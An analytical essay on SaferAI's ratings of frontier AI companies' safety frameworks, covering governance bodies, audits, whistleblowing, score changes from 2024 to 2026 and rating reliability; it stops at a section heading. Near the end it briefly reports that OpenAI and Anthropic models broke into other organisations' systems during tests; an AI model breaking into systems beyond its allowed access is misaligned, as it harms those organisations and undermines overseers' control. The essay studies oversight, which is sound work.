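| Decision-making | 25% | An owner for each risk, a management risk committee, rules for release decisions, procedures for incidents | 34% | 79% |
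| Advice and challenge | 20% | A risk officer, an advisory committee, people who can challenge management, a central risk team, systems for tracking and reporting risk | 14% | 69% |
| Audit | 20% | Internal auditors who review risks and safeguards, independent outside auditors | 15% | 83% |
| Board oversight | 20% | A board committee for risk, a further oversight body outside the board | 3% | 83% |
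| Culture | 10% | Commitment from leaders, training and drills, protection for whistleblowers | 18% | 72% |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reporting on risks and governance, information sharing with governments and other companies | 37% | 85% |

Audit and board oversight have only two criteria each, so each criterion is worth 2.5 of the 100 overall points. Naming an owner for every risk is worth about 1.6 points. Having an executive risk officer, the central figure in the second line of defense, is worth 0.8.

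### Making the decision

Microsoft comes closest to naming risk owners. It scores 75% because it delegates risk management to designated senior executives. Half the companies score 10% or less.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is the only rated company with a management committee devoted to risk. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. G42 scores 90% for this committee, one step below full marks, under a rating framework that SaferAI helped to write. Judging by their titles, none of the four builds or sells models, which should protect them from commercial pressure. But G42 scores 0% in the summary table both for naming risk owners and for board oversight, so the company's own framework leaves unclear who answers to the committee and who supervises it.

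Companies score highest on the rules for release decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each get 75% for setting out who decides and on what basis. These scores show that the procedure is clear, not that anyone independent takes part, and top executives usually have final authority. For incidents, NVIDIA gets 75% because it commits to regular safety drills. xAI describes its responses in more detail but gets 50% because it leaves every step to its own discretion.

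### Objecting to it

OpenAI has the most developed advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The group reviews both, judges whether the model has reached a threshold and how much risk remains, and recommends what to do next to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. The raters gave the group 90% as an advisory committee.

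No company scores above 50% for challenging management. OpenAI is held to 50% because its leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", referring to its Safety Advisory Group. Leaders are most likely to skip an adviser when they are in a hurry or expect to dislike the advice, which is when they most need it. G42 gets 50% because SaferAI finds it plausible that the company's governance board challenges management, although that board makes the decisions itself. NVIDIA gets 50% for interviewing its engineering teams about AI capabilities and threats, which gathers information but doesn't give anyone the standing to object.

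Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, the only post of this kind that the raters found. Nine companies get 0%. The officer oversees the policy and makes sure it has enough resources, as a second-line risk officer would. But the officer also approves training and deployment decisions, as a risk owner would, and is badly placed to challenge a release they helped approve. Stelling and colleagues can't tell which line the post belongs to. It seems to earn Anthropic marks in both, because they also cite it in explaining the company's 50% for risk ownership.

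People who can object also need to hear about problems. Amazon gets 50% for reporting any test result above a critical threshold to its chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice president responsible for the team that developed the model.

### Checking it afterwards

Seven of the twelve companies get 0% for internal audit. Microsoft gets the highest mark, 50%, because it states that its wider corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit", apply to its framework. The raters couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine the AI risks and safeguards or only confirm that staff had followed the procedures.

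If a company promises to make its models resist jailbreaks, a procedural audit would confirm that the team ran its tests on schedule and that the right people signed the report. A substantive audit would examine whether the tests were hard enough and whether the safeguards worked. A company could pass a procedural audit every year even if a determined criminal could easily get past its safeguards.

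Outside audits are more common but often have the same limit. G42 gets 90% for annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework" and for seeking expert advice on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic gets 75% for a third-party review about once a year, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 describes its audits as compliance checks too, so Anthropic may have lost some marks for being frank about what its review leaves out. OpenAI gets 50% because it commits to outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of whether it follows its framework.

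### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, score well for having a board committee, with 90% each. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports on them, and the board can reverse those decisions. The leadership can bypass the Safety Advisory Group, but this oversight partly makes up for that if the committee hears about the decision in time.

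At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. That gives directors real power, but they can't independently check their own decision. Oddly, SaferAI gives this arrangement the same mark as OpenAI's.

Anthropic gets 25% for board oversight because it has no designated risk committee, although its board approves policy changes and receives the reports on models. It gets 75% for having a second oversight body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ten companies get 0% on that criterion. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic consulted the Trust on policy changes and, before releasing a model, sent it the reports behind the decision. The Trust could object but had no stated power to stop a release, which may be why Anthropic didn't score higher.

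The Trust's main power is over appointments. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explains that the Trust gains the power over time to elect a majority of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman were Anthropic's outside counsel. Because the Trust can replace directors, it has some influence over every decision they make, even if it has no vote on a particular release.

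### Culture and transparency

Anthropic scores 90% for its treatment of staff who speak up. In its May 2025 policy, it let them report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised a policy against retaliation, and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Reports about the officer could go to the board. Other reports went to the officer, which was a weakness because the officer also approved releases. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for staff to report harmful uses of its services and a forum where they can suggest safety improvements. OpenAI has a whistleblower policy but gets 25% because it doesn't commit to protecting people from retaliation.

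NVIDIA scores highest on risk culture, at 75%, for making risk part of the daily work of its engineers, researchers and product managers. The criterion on tone from the top is much easier to satisfy. xAI gets 50% on it partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Tone from the top has the same weight as whistleblowing.

On transparency, Microsoft gets 90% for explaining how its framework fits into its wider corporate governance. Google DeepMind gets 10%, having removed the names of its councils in version 3.0 of its framework. G42 and Anthropic both get 90% for saying what they will share and with whom. G42, for instance, promises to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the United Arab Emirates government.

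### Why the ceiling is high and the median low

At least one company scores 75% or more on sixteen of the twenty governance criteria, compared with only three of the fifteen criteria for risk analysis and evaluation. But the high governance marks belong to different companies. The peer ceiling describes an imaginary company with Microsoft's risk owners, G42's committee, OpenAI's advisers, Anthropic's risk officer and Naver's board. A typical real company has one or two such features and scores low on the other criteria. The median mark is 0% for a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, a central risk team and internal audit. Companies tend either to have these roles and bodies or to lack them entirely, which pushes marks toward the extremes and widens the gap between the median of 20% and the ceiling of 75%.

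The ceilings in the table above combine to 78%. The main text's 75% is lower because it gives Microsoft 50% for internal audit, where the summary table gives 75%. Similar changes account for some of the double governance scores in the study. xAI's 19% becomes 16% if its mark for risk ownership falls from 75% to 25%, as it does in the main text. G42's 42% becomes 38% if internal audit falls from 50% to 25% and incident procedures from 75% to 50%. (Another passage gives G42 10% for internal audit, which would make its total 37%.)

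Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, in that AI companies haven't taken up mature practices they could borrow from banking, nuclear power and aviation. Risk analysis may instead have an innovation problem, because there are no mature methods to adopt.

The marks give this some support, since a company could raise its governance score a lot by adding very little text. The summary table gives Amazon 0% for both a board risk committee and internal audit. As a listed American company, Amazon must already have an audit committee on its board. If it gave that committee the same powers over AI risk as OpenAI's committee has, and promised internal audit as Microsoft does, its governance score would rise from 22% to 36%, just above OpenAI's 35%.

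Amazon may, however, already do some of this without mentioning it in its framework. Stelling and colleagues offer that as one explanation for why Microsoft and Amazon, with their established corporate governance, score below Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, better documentation would raise their scores without making anyone safer. Companies could also publish practices they don't follow. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published governance frameworks and their actual safety practices, and listed independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies still fail to meet.

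Some of the gaps seem to reflect reluctance more than slow adoption. No company scores above 50% for people who can challenge management, for a central risk team or for internal audit. Banks have long had all three, but each limits the freedom of the executives who would have to set it up. Not everything in this dimension is mature, however. Having a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Morley and colleagues call a novel arrangement, is worth a tenth of the governance score.

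The two problems also overlap, because without a numerical tolerance or precise thresholds, a risk owner has no clear limit to respect and an auditor can check little except procedure. A company could copy every committee and role from a well-run bank and still have nobody who could show that a model was safe enough to release. The committees would still help, because directors who can reverse a release are useful even when they have to rely on judgment. But they would be much more useful with numbers that risk analysis can't yet supply.

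### The bodies and posts in late 2026

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, keeps the company's main arrangements: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Trust, anonymous reporting and the roughly annual procedural review. Staff can now send reports to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. The officer still approves decisions, interprets the policy and handles complaints about breaches of it, so it remains unclear which line the post belongs to.

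Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic now assesses the dangers of its models, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored contained such a promise. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

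In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. It has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its governance.

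OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the restructuring agreements, Kolter would not sit on the company's own board, but Fortune (2025) reported that he would be able to attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

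Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026 as its second specialist. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee is part of the nonprofit, which gives it some distance from the company's commercial interests, though Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

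The Foundation confirms that the committee oversees safety across all of OpenAI, but its announcement doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The only evidence about that group, and about G42's governance board and Microsoft's internal audit, is in the frameworks that SaferAI scored.

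## How the method and the scores changed from 2024 to 2026

SaferAI published ratings in October 2024 and July 2025 before it scored twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Between the first two editions, it changed the scale, the criteria and the documents it read, so a company's score could change a lot even if the company changed nothing. Both the method and the scores have changed much less since July 2025.

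| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 | Date of the framework behind the March 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% | April 2025 |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 20% | September 2025 |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% | August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | "Very weak" | – | – | None published |

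### The October 2024 edition

SaferAI's first edition rated six companies' risk management on a scale from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). Chow reported scores only for the highest- and lowest-rated companies, Anthropic with 2.2 and xAI with 0. Anthropic's score counted as "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI were rated "very weak".

Press coverage of the second edition supplies some of the missing earlier scores. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in July 2025 that Meta had previously scored 14%, which is 0.7 out of 5. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind had scored twice as much as Meta, or about 28%. Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 converts to 44%. TIME also reported that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025, which would put OpenAI below 28% in 2024.

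The first edition had three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. SaferAI scored a company's procedures for testing its models under risk tolerance and analysis, but now scores them under risk treatment. Even dimensions with similar names therefore don't cover the same things across editions.

SaferAI left out governance to avoid counting the same strength twice. A company with an independent risk officer will probably set better thresholds and check its safeguards more carefully, so giving marks for the officer as well as for the thresholds and checks would reward the company twice. SaferAI still considered governance important and said it wanted to cover it in the next edition.

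xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos told Chow he hoped the company would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update its grade. xAI released a draft framework about four months later, in February 2025.

Anthropic's score of 2.2 was out of date almost immediately, because the company released a new version of its policy in October 2024. When SaferAI introduced the ratings on a forum, it noted that they did not yet account for the new version.

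### The July 2025 edition

The second edition came out on 17 July 2025 with 65 criteria, scores from 0% to 100%, and governance as a fourth dimension. The raters now read only the companies' safety frameworks. That would have been difficult a year earlier, when several large developers had no framework. Campos told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans". Most of the frameworks SaferAI now rates were a response to the Seoul commitments.

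No company scored above "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in 2024, and Anthropic lost its "moderate" label. xAI's score rose by 18 percentage points and Meta's by eight.

The Future of Life Institute released its own index the same day. It graded seven companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which SaferAI does not rate (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). Six outside experts graded each company on its policies, research papers, news coverage and any private information it chose to supply. According to TIME, they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D. Both organisations ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind and the institute's experts did the reverse. Semafor presented the two reports as agreeing. They are not fully independent evidence,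 because the institute's score sheet for risk management uses the same weights as SaferAI's rating.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 scores are not comparable

Anthropic's score fell by nine points between the two editions and Google DeepMind's by about eight. SaferAI told TIME that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences, but did not say how much. Rough estimates are possible for some of the changes.

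The narrower scope probably mattered most for Google DeepMind. Campos told TIME that the company scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. Raters could give credit for that research in 2024 but not in 2025. A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the reports left out some of the company's safety efforts. SaferAI's rating does leave some out, but deliberately. Campos also called the release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure", but this criticism shouldn't have affected a rating based only on frameworks.

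Adding governance made Google DeepMind's fall larger and Anthropic's smaller. Nobody has published the July 2025 scores in enough detail to show this, but the March 2026 scores are close enough to use instead. Without governance, Google DeepMind's three remaining dimensions average 23%, three points above its total, and Anthropic's average 29%, five points below its total. Governance also put Anthropic in first place, since OpenAI would lead by about three points on the other dimensions.

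TIME attributed Anthropic's fall partly to a change in its policy. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic removed commitments to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. "That's very bad process," Campos said. The complaint about timing is fair, because a company that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it gives outsiders little reason to rely on its other commitments. But the change can explain only a small part of the nine-point fall. Containment measures together are worth 4.4 points of the current total, so a fall of 25 percentage points in Anthropic's containment score would lower its total by about one point. A weaker security target might lower it a little more.

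Most of the fall therefore comes from the October 2024 revision of the policy, the narrower scope and the more detailed checklist. A more detailed checklist can lower a score by itself. If a company says in general terms that it will keep risk acceptable, a rater who gives a single mark for risk tolerance might award 1 out of 5, or 20%. The current rating divides risk tolerance into five stricter criteria, and companies with such a statement typically get 3% to 7%.

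The rises at xAI and Meta are easier to interpret. Both companies published frameworks in February 2025, and their scores rose even though the raters no longer counted anything else they published. The size of the gains still depends on the change of method. xAI's gain, for example, includes its short-lived 57% for risk tolerance.

SaferAI could separate the effects by scoring the October 2024 documents with the July 2025 checklist. Without that, the safest comparison is between companies in the same edition. One can reasonably say that Meta overtook Google DeepMind once SaferAI considered only frameworks, but not that Google DeepMind's risk management got worse by a third.

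### Comparisons since July 2025

Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed so that readers can compare a company's successive frameworks. The criteria, scale and weights seem largely unchanged since July 2025, though the raters reworded at least one criterion on risk tolerance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not revise their frameworks between the two sets of scores. OpenAI's score stayed the same, while Anthropic's and Meta's each fell by one point. This suggests that a difference of a point or two between editions means very little.

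The individual marks changed much more than the totals. Meta's lower marks for halting development and for describing a risk tolerance in words together reduce its total by about 1.6 points. Some marks on other criteria presumably went up, and averaging over 65 criteria removes much of the disagreement. A change in a single mark may come from the rater, so comparing the two texts is a better way to tell whether a company has improved on that criterion.

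Extending the ratings from five companies to twelve also makes the industry look worse. The median score fell from 22% in July 2025 to 18% now, but for the original five companies it fell only from 22% to 21%. The rest of the decline comes from adding companies such as Magic, Naver and Cohere, which had no score in July.

SaferAI no longer rates Mistral AI. In 2024 it considered all of a company's public documents, and it rated Mistral AI "very weak". It now rates only companies that have published a framework, and Mistral AI did not publish the one it had promised in Seoul. xAI got 0 in 2024 for publishing almost nothing, but a company that did the same today would get no score. If SaferAI gave 0% to each of the six signatories without a framework, the median would fall from 18% to about 14%. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of the frameworks' content, but it keeps the companies that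 did least off the bottom of the table.

### xAI's revision

xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version in August. Stelling and colleagues list two changes that lowered its marks.

| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 version | Criteria on which xAI lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | xAI commits to having outside experts attack its safeguards | xAI "may also provide" outside red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications | Outside verification of deployment measures, repetition of tests by outsiders, outside audit |
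| Discretionary language | xAI "would" act, and would notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may" act, and "may notify" law enforcement | Outside verification of deployment measures, outside audit, incident procedures, information sharing |

(The number that the study prints beside outside audit belongs to internal audit everywhere else, which is probably a slip.)

The change to outside testing is larger than it looks in the table. Experts who attack a model's safeguards can find weaknesses that the company missed, but reading an unredacted report, which even then is optional in the August version, shows them only what the company already knew and wrote down.

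Some of the new caution is easier to justify. xAI changed "qualified" outside testers in the draft to "vetted and qualified" ones in the final version, which is sensible if they will see details that could help someone build a weapon. A duty to call the police immediately could also be hard to apply when the evidence of a crime is ambiguous. But xAI could have specified how much evidence it needs before it calls them, instead of writing "may notify", which would allow it to say nothing about an attack that it knew was under way.

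xAI lost marks under both risk treatment and risk governance for dropping a single promise about outside testing. SaferAI left governance out in 2024 to avoid this kind of double counting. The effect is small here because each criterion has a low weight. If xAI's marks for outside audit, incident procedures and information sharing each fell by 25 percentage points, its total would fall by about 1.1 points.

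xAI's overall score fell by two points, from 18% to 16%, which is less than its lower mark for risk tolerance would have cost it on its own (nearly four points). Some of its other marks must have risen, including the one for halting development, which added 1.3 points. Anyone who looked only at the total would see a slight decline and miss that xAI had withdrawn its commitment to outside testing.

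The final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before the final version, and Stelling and colleagues note that its results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen and would have been triggered by models that posed little danger, or it may have removed them because Grok 4 crossed them. The company did not publish a rationale that would let outsiders tell which. The February document was only a draft, so xAI had not formally adopted the thresholds, and dropping them is a weaker case than abandoning a policy in force.

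### Google DeepMind's revision

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". Stelling and colleagues found five changes from version 2.0 that weakened it. One is the provision that lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. The table shows the other four.

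| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Criteria on which Google DeepMind lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Names the evidence to use, including misuse incidents, continued testing and updated threat models | "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Updates to safety cases | A safety case "will be updated" through red teaming and revised threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
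| Capability thresholds | Specific descriptions for weapons, two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and an example of doubled speed for AI research | General descriptions and a single definition for cyber | KRI thresholds in words, risk tolerance in words |
| Oversight | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" | Advisory committee |

Google DeepMind dropped a fixed baseline and an example figure from its threshold for AI research. Version 2.0 described a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress, while Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Suppose that progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, then at 1.6 units in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. Under the old wording, a model responsible for the increase would reach the example figure in 2026. Under the new wording, the company could count 2025 as part of the historical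 record and compare 2.2 with 1.6, which would make the increase look much smaller. The threshold can therefore become harder to reach as AI speeds up research, which is the development it is supposed to detect. Even the old figure was only an example, so the company already had some room for interpretation.

The weapons threshold became vaguer in a similar way. Version 2.0 mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), whereas version 3.0 refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". The new wording could be an improvement if the company published the scenarios and said how much uplift would meet the threshold, because a realistic scenario is closer to the danger than a list of technical tasks. Without those details, outsiders can check less than before.

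Stelling and colleagues report lower marks for thresholds stated in words but mention no effect on the separate criterion for numerical thresholds. This is odd, because much of what Google DeepMind removed was numerical.

The study's main text gives Google DeepMind 75% for monitoring its safeguards, but the appendix gives it a lower mark. The revision may explain the difference. The raters lowered this mark when version 3.0 came out, so the 75% could be left over from version 2.0, although that would mean someone updated the quotation beside it and forgot the number.

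Google DeepMind's overall score is 20% for both versions, so increases in other marks must have offset any losses. The study's list includes only changes that weakened the framework, so it does not show which marks rose or whether better text was the reason. The list is good evidence that particular promises became weaker, but it cannot show that version 3.0 is worse overall.

### A commitment that OpenAI dropped

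Companies had been removing commitments before SaferAI could track them. In the first version of its framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new kinds of risk and admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues mention this in a footnote on the search for unknown risks, an area where no company now scores above 10%. SaferAI rates the framework's second version, from April 2025.

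The search for unknown risks is worth five points of the total score. If OpenAI had kept its workstream for this search and received 50% for it, its score would be at least two points higher and it would have overtaken Anthropic. OpenAI promised to do this work when the field had less experience than it has now, which weakens the argument that companies don't promise it because nobody knows how to do it. It is unclear, though, how much of the work OpenAI did.

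### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had closed their assessment period. They had re-scored xAI and Google DeepMind when those companies revised their frameworks in 2025, but they did not score Anthropic's new version. Doing so would have meant marking the rewritten policy on 65 criteria and then checking the results against those of eleven other companies.

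The most prominent change is that Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic published extensive reasoning for its decision. They cite it when discussing the view that flexibility is valuable in a young field and that rigid commitments can distort a company's risk assessments.

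The worry about distortion is plausible. If a test result above a threshold would stop a company's most important project, everyone involved has a reason to find fault with the test, and they will tend to judge ambiguous results as just below the threshold. A company that did not have to stop might describe the danger to the public more honestly, but it might also go ahead without reducing it. The argument is therefore stronger if someone outside the company can act on the honest assessment. The outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are a small step in that direction, although the reviewers can only publish their concerns.

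Publishing reasons makes a revision easier to judge, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that every company log its changes and explain each one. A log would have helped with xAI's missing thresholds. It would mainly save outsiders from comparing two long documents line by line, and it would leave a record of the company's reasons that they could later compare with what it did. A company could still weaken its policy, and could probably find a respectable explanation for doing so.

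Losing the pause commitment would lower Anthropic's score by at most about 1.6 points. A drop of that size would put OpenAI first if nothing else changed. Anthropic's new promise that outside reviewers may publish freely would add at most 0.19 points. The policy changed in so many other ways that these estimates aren't enough to predict its score.

### How current the ratings are

By October 2026, the frameworks behind the March 2026 scores of the five leading developers were between 13 and 20 months old. METR's list of frameworks includes the same versions that SaferAI scored for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, so its 34% score applies to a policy that is no longer in force. The score is still a useful baseline for judging the new version, but it doesn't describe Anthropic's current commitments.

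The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

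These grades cannot be used to update SaferAI's scores, because the index covers much more than frameworks. Anthropic got a C+ in July 2025 and again a year later, after it had given up its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. SaferAI would give credit for that work only if OpenAI's framework committed the company to continuing it.

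SaferAI scores companies' commitments, so the finding about weakened commitments suggests that newer ratings could be lower for some of the largest companies. The drop may be small, since the 2025 revisions barely changed the totals.

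## What the scores can and cannot show

SaferAI measures what companies promise. Anthropic's score of 34% and Cohere's 8% are therefore evidence that Anthropic promises more, some evidence that its promised procedures are better, and very little evidence that it behaves more safely.

SaferAI's raters had read only companies' policies, but when Semafor covered the July 2025 ratings, it explained that 100% means a company "implemented" its safeguards "in an exemplary fashion". SaferAI's own scale makes it easy to confuse policy with practice, because it refers to thorough and exemplary implementation.

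### Promises, procedures and practice

xAI is a clear example of a company that didn't do what it had written. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The framework was still a draft, which is a partial excuse. The final version came out a month later, and the raters gave xAI 75% for public reporting on risks, the same mark as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. By SaferAI's rules that is correct, because the raters take each document at face value.

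The opposite error is also possible, since a company with careful staff but a sparse policy will score badly. Stelling and colleagues write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They add that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

They suggest that future work compare the promises with model reports, case studies or interviews. With only twelve companies to study, the correlation between scores and practice would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

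SaferAI's scores for five companies can already be roughly compared with grades from the Future of Life Institute, which cover how companies assess the risks of their current models and count only what they have done. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. SaferAI gives Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, Meta 21% and xAI 16%. The two sets roughly agree, except that Google DeepMind does much better on what it has done than on what it has promised. That is mildly encouraging for SaferAI, but five companies are too few to establish much, and the institute assessed newer models.

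The institute also found gaps between companies' policies and their practices. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, SaferAI's two highest-rated companies, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A high score therefore does not guarantee safe conduct, but these incidents do not show that better frameworks fail to reduce risk.

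Raters can only partly judge a procedure's quality from the text. They can see whether a threshold is precise and whether the company gives reasons for it, but not whether it is set at the right level. A company could set a precise threshold so high that a dangerous model stayed below it, or promise an outside audit and hire auditors without the necessary expertise. Stelling and colleagues say they would need internal documents and data on how well safeguards work to detect such problems.

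The Future of Life Institute reports, for example, that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer their external testers payment, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A promise of outside testing is worth less if thousands of employees may already have been using the model.

### What happens under different weights

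Stelling and colleagues weight the four dimensions equally, but readers who prefer other weights can recalculate the ranking. The table leaves out one dimension at a time and averages the other three. It uses the rounded scores from the study's main text, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful.

| Company | All four dimensions | Without risk identification | Without risk analysis and evaluation | Without risk treatment | Without risk governance |
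|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33.7% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 24% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 21% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| xAI | 16% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
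| NVIDIA | 16% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Naver | 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every version of the ranking, and Magic, Naver and Cohere take the bottom three. The order in between depends heavily on the weights. Microsoft comes fourth when risk identification is left out of the score and ninth when risk treatment is left out.

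Leaving out governance changes the top of the table most. OpenAI passes Anthropic, and G42 drops from third to fifth. OpenAI would also lead if governance's weight were only reduced, from 25% of the total to less than about 19%, with the rest divided equally. Below about 14%, G42 would fall behind Meta.

So a reader can rely on the broad groups but not on the exact rankings. Even the groups depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, which this test doesn't vary. For example, someone who thought it was too early to set a numerical risk tolerance might drop the criteria about it.

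### How much depends on the raters

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and that reasonable people could disagree about an ambiguous passage. They report no statistic for agreement between raters in their main text. Cohen's kappa, a common one, measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance. It requires them to score separately, but SaferAI's reviewers started from a colleague's marks.

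If such disagreement typically made each mark 12.5 points too high or too low, half the distance between 25% and 50%, and the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out over 65 criteria. With SaferAI's weights, a rough calculation puts the typical error at about two points for a company's total and nearly three for the gap between two companies.

If that is about right, we can learn almost nothing from the one-point gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI and between Meta and Google DeepMind, but scoring error could not easily explain the nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42. The real error could be smaller, because many marks are 0% and raters will rarely disagree about a practice that a framework never mentions. It could also be larger, because one researcher gave the initial marks in three of the four dimensions. If that person read one company's writing style too generously, the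 errors would not cancel out.

The published reasons for all 780 marks partly make up for the missing statistic. An outsider can check whether quotations are genuine, whether the reasoning follows the checklist, and whether companies with similar wording got similar marks. They can also look for passages the raters missed, since the frameworks total little more than 100 pages.

Readers can't tell from SaferAI's reasons how someone who hadn't seen them would have scored the frameworks. A second team could find out by scoring a random sample of perhaps 100 company-criterion pairs using only the frameworks and checklists. This would take much less work than the original study and would show which criteria scorers disagree on most.

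The study's references also need checking, because three lead to unrelated papers. The source for the claim that older industries learned safety from accidents is a paper on how drivers control their speed in fog. One of the four sources for the claim that companies respond to public evaluation is about contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian school students. These errors don't affect the scores, but the other three sources for the claim about public evaluation concern corporate reputation in general, so the evidence that ratings change AI companies' behaviour is indirect at best.

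### SaferAI's work for G42

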